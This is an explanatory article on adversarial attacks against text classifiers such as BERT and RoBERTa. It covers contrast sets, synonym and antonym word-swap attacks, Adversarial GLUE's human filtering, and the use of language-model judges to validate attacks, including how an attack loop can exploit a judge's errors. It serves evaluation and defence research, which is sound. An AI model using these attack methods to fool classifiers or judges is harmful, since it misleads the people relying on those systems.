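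Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For sentiment, three experts re-edited the 488 test reviews that Kaushik's crowd workers had already reversed. One reviewer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper", was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". One expert changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", two words out of 35, which is well within the 20% that the genetic attack may change. The "bad review" remains, which could mislead a classifier that mostly counts negative words.

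BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the experts' versions. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edited reviews, so the edits hadn't made the reviews harder to understand. The crowd workers' edits had lowered BERT's accuracy by only about five points, so the experts' edits seem to have been harder for BERT.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every text right, including the original. BERT's consistency was 77.8%. Each review here has one edited version, and each text has only two possible labels, so we can work out what kinds of mistakes BERT made.

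- It was right about the original and wrong about the edit in 93.8 − 77.8 = 16.0% of pairs.
- It was wrong about the original and right about the edit in 84.2 − 77.8 = 6.4% of pairs.

In both cases BERT gave the two versions the same label. The percentages add up to 100.2, so there is a small error somewhere, but they leave practically no pairs in which BERT changed its label and was wrong both times. Nearly all its mistakes were failures to react to the edit, and the 16.0% exactly fit the definition of an obstinate example.

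The drop was larger on some other tasks. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the experts added reasoning steps, reordered events and changed words such as "shortest" to "longest". The model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. A good score on a contrast set proves less than a bad one, because the experts write only a few of the possible edits.

### Why resisting small changes can cause the fault

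A common defence against attacks is to train a classifier to keep its label whenever a change to the input is smaller than some limit ε. Tramèr and colleagues show that this can make the classifier miss changes that alter the correct label. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest such change to a text or image x. If the measure of size is imperfect, some harmless change to x may be larger than ε*(x). A limit large enough to cover that harmless change also covers the smallest change that alters the correct label, so the classifier is trained to keep its label for both.

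- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the training doesn't cover that harmless change, and the classifier may wrongly change its label.
- If ε is ε*(x) or larger, the training covers the change that alters the correct label, and a classifier that has learned its lesson will wrongly keep its label.

No choice of ε protects against both errors. Tramèr and colleagues found the second error in experiments with handwritten digits. Among images altered enough for people to read a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist alterations, agreed 8% of the time. They also trained networks with increasingly large limits and found that agreement with people fell as the limit grew.

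Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal that a classifier ignores changes that should alter its prediction. A classifier can fit its training data while ignoring all changes up to size ε, as long as no two training examples with different labels are within ε of each other. Digit datasets contain few images halfway between a 3 and a 5, and review datasets rarely contain the same review with one opinion reversed. Test data usually lack such examples too.

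If the training data include a counterfactual pair, such as the "boring, blasphemous" review and its "fascinating, soulful" version, with opposite labels, a classifier cannot get both right while ignoring the three words that differ.

### The neighbours of "terrible"

The same thing happens with words. In the original vectors of the invented example used to explain counter-fitting, "appalling" is 0.15 from "terrible", "fantastic" is 0.25 away and "horrific" is 0.40 away. Suppose we train a classifier to give a review the same label when we replace "terrible" with any word within a certain radius.

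| Radius | Neighbours covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | appalling | May change its label for "horrific" |
| 0.30 | appalling, fantastic | Misreads "fantastic", and may change its label for "horrific" |
| 0.45 | appalling, fantastic, horrific | Misreads "fantastic" |

Any radius that covers "horrific" also covers "fantastic". After counter-fitting, a radius of 0.30 would cover only the two good synonyms, but opposites missing from the antonym lists could still be close neighbours.

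With the original vectors and a radius of 0.45, training might replace "terrible" at random with itself or one of its three neighbours, always keeping the negative label. About a quarter of the copies of "This movie had terrible acting" would say "fantastic acting" and still be labelled negative. A classifier that learned this perfectly would pass any robustness test based on the same neighbours, but it would always classify "This movie had fantastic acting" as negative.

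Since "terrible" is a neighbour of "fantastic", the training would also use copies of positive reviews that say "terrible acting" and keep the positive label. After seeing both words with both labels, the classifier would learn to ignore them. In a long review, other words might still lead it to the right answer, but this five-word review contains no other opinion.

### Measuring the trade-off in text

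Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with the *SAFER* method, which randomly replaces words with their neighbours during training. Two words counted as neighbours if their GloVe vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They then attacked the models by replacing words with neighbours as synonyms, and separately by replacing one word per text with a WordNet antonym. The antonym attack succeeds if the model's label stays the same.

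The two tasks were MNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP). In QQP, the model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. The table also shows balanced adversarial training, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

| Model and task | Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | *SAFER* | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
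| RoBERTa, MNLI | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| | *SAFER* | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| BERT, QQP | Ordinary | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| | *SAFER* | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| | Balanced | 15.7% | 16.2% |

*SAFER* made the models much harder to fool with synonyms and somewhat easier to fool with antonyms. In one successful antonym attack, "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" became "What's the sameness...", and BERT was still 97.6% confident that the altered question duplicated one about the main difference.

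Balanced training shows the model two altered versions of each text, one with synonyms (xₛ) and one with an antonym (xₐ). It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. Training with this penalty protected less well against synonyms than *SAFER* did, but it protected better than ordinary training against both attacks.

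The trade-off doesn't always occur. A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training, cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT on MNLI from 36.6% to 21.7% and left the antonym attack's rate almost unchanged, at 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

The antonym figures are probably too high as well. The attack searches for an antonym that leaves the model's label unchanged, so it tends to select antonyms that don't change the correct label either, such as "bad" for "great" in the earlier example about the weather.

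### Current language models

A current language model would almost certainly label "This movie had fantastic acting" correctly. Recent studies find that models have more trouble with negation and with edits that the rest of the text contradicts.

*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) has the closest recent test to a reversed review, though the models it used are now old. It reversed the sentiment of messages that included Swahili and mixed-language text. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.960 to 0.980 after the reversal, while the score of the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B fell from 0.783 to 0.349, partly because it gave incomplete answers. GPT-4 wrote the reversed messages and often turned local shorthand into English or standard Swahili, which may have made them easier, especially for GPT-4 models.

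Standard inference datasets are a weak test of negation. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), earlier researchers found that these datasets contain few negations, and that deleting one often leaves the label unchanged. Those researchers built a harder test by taking 500 sentence pairs from each of three datasets, adding negations to make three new versions of each pair, and having people label the new versions.

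In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) used much simpler sentences. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", a model had to say whether "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Qwen3-8B got 100% of these cases right and Phi-4 Mini 90.5%. With two irrelevant sentences added, the two models scored 98.9% and 89.4% across all combinations of affirmative and negative sentences. But four of the seven small models tested scored below 60% when the given sentence and the one to be judged described different events, such as visits to different places, and the right answer was "cannot be determined".

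Models do worse on other tests of negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models were nearly perfect on positive prompts, but all were significantly worse on negated ones. The negation affected the models' internal computations, but often not enough to change the answer.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models negated versions of questions they had answered correctly, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These results don't carry over directly to sentiment, because the model has to produce a different answer instead of choosing between two labels. People also rarely ask questions like these, so a model may treat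 the "not" as a mistake.

Programming problems allow a test closer to a word swap. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems and made up to ten edits to each that reversed key words, such as changing "max" to "min". They then ran each model's program on the original problem's tests, where a pass meant that the model had solved the old problem. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests, and the three models marketed as better at reasoning were no more responsive to the edits than the other three. The share of programs that correctly followed the edits must be lower than 54%, because broken programs also failed.

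In the runs that gave the 54% figure, the function the model had to complete kept its original name, which described the old task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with a neutral one, the share of programs that failed the old tests rose to about 66%. Like "horror" in a reversed film review, the old name was still a cue for the previous answer.

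## Filtering attacked sentences by human votes and by language models

When a program swaps words in a text, it reuses the original label, so somebody has to check that the label still applies. People who rewrite a review to reverse its opinion already know the correct label of the new version. For the Adversarial GLUE benchmark, five people voted on each text that passed a set of automatic filters. Some recent attack papers use a language model instead of human voters, which is cheaper but adds a second model that can make mistakes.

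### Five votes per text

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses 14 attack methods to make harder versions of five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. The five are SST-2 (film reviews), QQP (question pairs), MNLI and RTE (both natural language inference), and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

The attacks on words and sentence structure targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. The candidates then went through four steps.

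1. Drop any text that doesn't fool all three models.
2. Drop any word-level attack that changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks that restructure the whole sentence, keep the versions with the highest BERTScore.
3. Have five crowd workers label each remaining text. To qualify, a worker had to get at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples right.
4. Keep the text if at least four of the five agree and their label is the original one.

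"This movie had terrible acting" would fail the second step with any replacement, because changing one of its five words changes 20% of the text. In a longer review, all five workers would presumably call the "fantastic" version positive. They would agree with each other but not with the original label, so that version would be dropped, while the "horrific" version would stay.

The voting rule also removes texts that people find ambiguous, though not all of them. If each worker independently gives the original label with probability p, a text passes with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). That is 92% when p is 0.9, and 19% when p is 0.5, meaning workers are evenly split between two labels.

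### What the 90% figure means

Wang and colleagues report the share of each attack's successes that the whole process removed.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 90.0% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| TextFooler | 90.6% | 97.6% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 89.8% | 96.1% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| PSO | 90.7% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
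| CompAttack (mixes the other methods) | 86.6% | 95.5% | 90.7% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| T3 (alters the sentence through its syntax tree) | 89.3% | 96.3% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| SCPN (rephrases to a set structure) | 89.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 94.2% | 96.6% |

An eighth method, AdvFever, rewrites sentences by rule and rarely fooled the models. TextBugger did best overall, probably because readers can still recognize a misspelled word such as "fo01ish".

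The paper's detailed breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the attacked texts either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the candidates before anyone read them. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label. With values near the middle of these ranges, 100 candidates would lose 75 to the automatic filters, 9 to disagreement and 6 to a changed label, leaving 10. People would have rejected 15 of the 25 they saw, or 60%, which is still high but well below 90%.

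A text that fails an automatic filter can still be a good attack. For example, a review that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can expose a real error by BERT. The first filter may even favour antonyms, since good classifiers respond to them, so the texts that reached the workers could have contained a higher share of changed labels than the raw output.

The vote also covers only the label, so an attacked sentence can pass even if its meaning has changed. One MNLI premise in the benchmark originally said that a woman flung back the left side of her coat, and BERT-Attack changed "coat" to "sleeve". The hypothesis is that her coat was long enough to cover her knees. Neither version of the premise confirms or contradicts this, so the label stays "neutral" although the premise now describes something else.

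Wang and colleagues excluded about 35% of the test set from this vote because they already considered those texts valid. These were texts that people wrote or designed by template, and texts with an added distraction, such as a random web address.

### The 2021 scores

All six models in the table are the large versions. The last two columns cover only the texts from those two attacks.

| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | TextFooler's texts | BERT-Attack's texts |
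|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

BERT did worse than random guessing, largely because the first filter kept only texts that had fooled another copy of BERT. Its score therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of altered texts fool it. The averages also include problems that are hard for other reasons. On one set of inference problems that people had written to fool earlier models, none of the six models got more than 27% right.

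Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85–92% on the voted texts, depending on the task. They measured it by comparing one randomly chosen vote per text with the majority. At least four of the five votes on every kept text match the majority, so this figure was very unlikely to fall far below 80%.

These scores are old, but the benchmark is still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes 576 texts from the benchmark, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses an extension called AdvGLUE++, made partly with TextFooler. A newer model's score on the 2021 texts mostly measures whether it resists attacks aimed at BERT and RoBERTa. The development set has also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have seen it in training.

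*Decomposed Trust* scores models' answers on the attacked texts against the original labels, so if an attack changed a text's correct label, a model that classified it correctly would be marked wrong.

### Asking a model for the label

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a word-substitution attack and uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to check the results of this attack and four earlier ones. All the texts GPT-4o judged had already fooled BERT, and the paper reports two measures.

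The consistency rate is the share of attacked texts to which GPT-4o assigns the correct label of the original text. The fully understood rate is the share that GPT-4o marks as fully understood.

The LBA attack fooled BERT on 90.7% of the MR reviews attacked, with a consistency rate of 66.2%. Multiplying these rates shows that BERT changed its answer and GPT-4o did not on about 60% of the reviews. GPT-4o also mislabelled 8.5% of unaltered MR reviews, so the attack does not explain all of the inconsistency. The consistency rate was 94.7% on the longer Yelp reviews, where there is more surrounding text to outweigh a bad swap.

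The fully understood rate was much lower, at 38.0% on MR and 32.4% on Yelp. In one restaurant review, the attack changed "top notch and prompt" service to "top buttocks and expeditious". A reader would still call the review positive, but might not say they fully understood it. Guo and colleagues don't report the rate for unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the attack caused.

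The two rates also don't show how many texts passed both tests. On MR, between 4% and 38% of LBA's texts could have passed both.

### Asking a model about the meaning

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) has a language model score the similarity of the original and altered texts from 1 to 10. An attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier and the similarity score is at least 7 when GPT-4o is the judge, or at least 6 when Llama-3-70B is. Llama-3-70B never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so any threshold from 3 to 6 would have had the same effect.

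They tried the check on two sentences that differ mainly in whether a project was a "complete success" or a "complete failure". USE gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, and GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. One pair is weak evidence, but the sentence encoders tended to miss this kind of reversal.

The next table shows how a judge that never made mistakes would treat three versions of "This movie had terrible acting".

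| Altered version | "Which label?" | "Is the meaning the same?" | "Do you fully understand it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horrific acting" | Negative, so accept | Yes, so accept | Yes, so accept |
| "fantastic acting" | Positive, so reject | No, so reject | Yes, so accept |
| "terrible lighting" | Negative, so accept | No, so reject | Yes, so accept |

The question about understanding does not filter out "fantastic", because the new sentence is clear, so it can only supplement one of the other two. The label and meaning questions give different results only for "terrible lighting". On a 1–10 scale, that version might get a 4 or a 7, since the two sentences have the same form and tone but a different complaint. Whether it passes would then depend on the threshold, and whoever sets it needs to know whether the attack has to keep the message or only the sentiment.

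A similarity score can also be high when the correct label has changed. In one of Sultana and colleagues' examples, a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it. The topic, the people and most of the words are the same, but the new claim might be true, and then "fake" would be the wrong label. In another example, "this person" replaced an insulting word for a woman in a tweet. The new tweet still rates her out of ten, but it could reasonably be labeled neither hateful nor offensive.

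### How far model judges agree with people

Guo and colleagues also had 10 volunteers label the sentiment of 50 attacked reviews per method. The table shows the share of reviews that received the original label.

| Attack | GPT-4o, MR | People, MR | GPT-4o, IMDB | People, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
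| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The percentages differ by at most 4.2 points, and both GPT-4o and the volunteers found HLA's IMDB reviews far worse than the others. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different texts. The volunteers read texts from attacks that were allowed about twice as many queries to BERT and generally changed fewer words.

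Two judges with similar averages can still disagree on individual texts. If each gives the original label to 66% of the reviews, they could agree on all of them or on as few as 32%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 55%. Finding out how often they agree requires comparing their answers on the same attacked texts.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement when they estimated that GPT-4 has a 10–20% error as a judge of changed labels. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, had its attacked rewrites checked separately by GPT-4o and by people. GPT-4o rated how well the rewrites kept the meaning at 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, depending on the method. Three people checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% "fluent and topically faithful". Their agreement with one another, not with GPT-4o, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where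 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 92% can't be taken as the share of texts that kept their meaning, because "fantastic acting" is also topically faithful to "terrible acting".

There is better data on ordinary text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's labels for hateful and harmless text matched human labels 86.4% of the time. The model called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. A model with this bias would be a poor check on attacks that soften abuse, because it would tend to call a harmless rewrite hateful and so count the classifier's correct answer as an error.

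Sultana and colleagues found similar faults when they manually checked some of their results. Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original message, and some altered news claims got high scores despite containing invented scenarios. They recommend GPT-4o as the better judge. These observations don't establish how often such errors occur.

### When the judge shares the victim's mistakes

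If the victim classifier is also the judge, the consistency rate is 0%, however good the swaps are. Every successful attack has F(x′) ≠ y, and the judge returns the same label, so J(x′) ≠ y. A judge that shares only some of the victim's mistakes lowers the rate less. For example, if "horrific" causes both models to misclassify a sentence, the judge rejects a good attack. Guo and colleagues avoided the extreme case by using GPT-4o to judge texts made to attack BERT.

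Asking about meaning avoids this trap, because a model can misclassify the sentiment of two sentences and still correctly rate them as having the same meaning. The risk is then mainly that too many attacks are counted as successful. In Sultana and colleagues' main tests, the victim model was also the judge. If such a model correctly labels a softened insult as not offensive, but also rates it as similar to the original, the attack counts as a success even though the model's label was right.

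They also ran a version in which GPT-4o judged attacks on Llama-3-70B. The table compares the success rates of their stronger method.

| Texts | Llama-3-70B as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| False news claims | 100% | 60.9% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.8% |

Llama-3-70B was the victim in both columns, and it appeared less vulnerable on all five datasets when a different model, GPT-4o, was the judge. But GPT-4o also wrote the altered texts in the second column, and the threshold rose from 6 to 7, so the difference can't be attributed to the change of judge alone.

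The judge here is part of the attack, which creates a further problem. The attack makes up to eight more attempts at each text and stops when one fools the classifier and passes the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad rewrites, and the attack submits eight independent bad rewrites that all change the label, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A judge's error rate can therefore be much higher on the attack's successes than on randomly chosen pairs. In *LBA*, GPT-4o judged the texts only after the attack had finished, so the attack couldn't exploit its mistakes in this way.

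The effect of a judge's errors on the final count is easy to work out if we know how often it makes them. Let a be the share of acceptable texts that the judge accepts, b the share of unacceptable texts that it accepts, and r the share of all texts that it accepts. The true share of acceptable texts is then

v = (r − b) / (a − b).

GPT-4o accepted about 66% of LBA's texts on MR. The error rates below are invented.

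| Acceptable texts accepted (a) | Unacceptable texts accepted (b) | True share (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 75% (shares some of the victim's mistakes) | 10% | 86% |
| 90% | 30% (misses many changes of label) | 60% |

The same 66% could therefore mean that anywhere from 60% to 86% of the texts are acceptable. Having the same judge rate more texts won't narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about a and b.

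### How many texts people need to check

People can bound the error by labelling a random sample of the attacked texts. Under the formula that Yang and colleagues used for random word swaps, 185 texts are enough to estimate the acceptable share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes about four times as many texts.

Using the judge's answers to divide up the sample reduces the work. Suppose an attack has 1,000 successes, of which the judge accepts 660 and rejects 340. People check 200 chosen at random from each group, and find that 90% of the accepted texts and 25% of the rejected ones are acceptable. The estimate is

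0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.68,

with a margin of about 3.4 points by the usual approximation. Checking 400 texts without regard to the judge's answers would give a margin of about 4.6 points. So even an unreliable judge saves some human effort, provided that people check the texts it rejected as well as those it accepted. If they look only at the accepted ones, they will never find the good attacks that it threw away.

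The sample used to validate a language-model judge has to come from the attack's final successes, not from ordinary text or random swaps, because the attack may have exploited the judge on those successes. Each attack and task needs its own sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, but a judge that passes it on unaltered reviews could still fail on attacked ones.

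Human annotators should not see the model judge's answer before giving their own. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels. When the labels were hidden, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. Showing the labels may be acceptable for producing labeled data quickly, but it is a bad way to measure how often the model is wrong.

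The form of the question also matters. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two linguists chose which of two altered texts better kept the original's meaning. The researchers used human judges because automatic measures had matched human judgement poorly in an earlier competition. Such a comparison can rank two attacks, but it can't show what share of the altered texts is acceptable, because both texts in a pair may be bad.

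Even a perfect sample can only show how closely the judge agrees with people, who often disagree about attacked text. Before the final selection for Adversarial GLUE, agreement among workers, measured by kappa, averaged 0.26 on SST-2 and 0.11 on QNLI. Many of those texts therefore had no agreed label for a model to match. Counting them separately, as neither successes nor failures, avoids recording a classifier error on a text that people can't classify.
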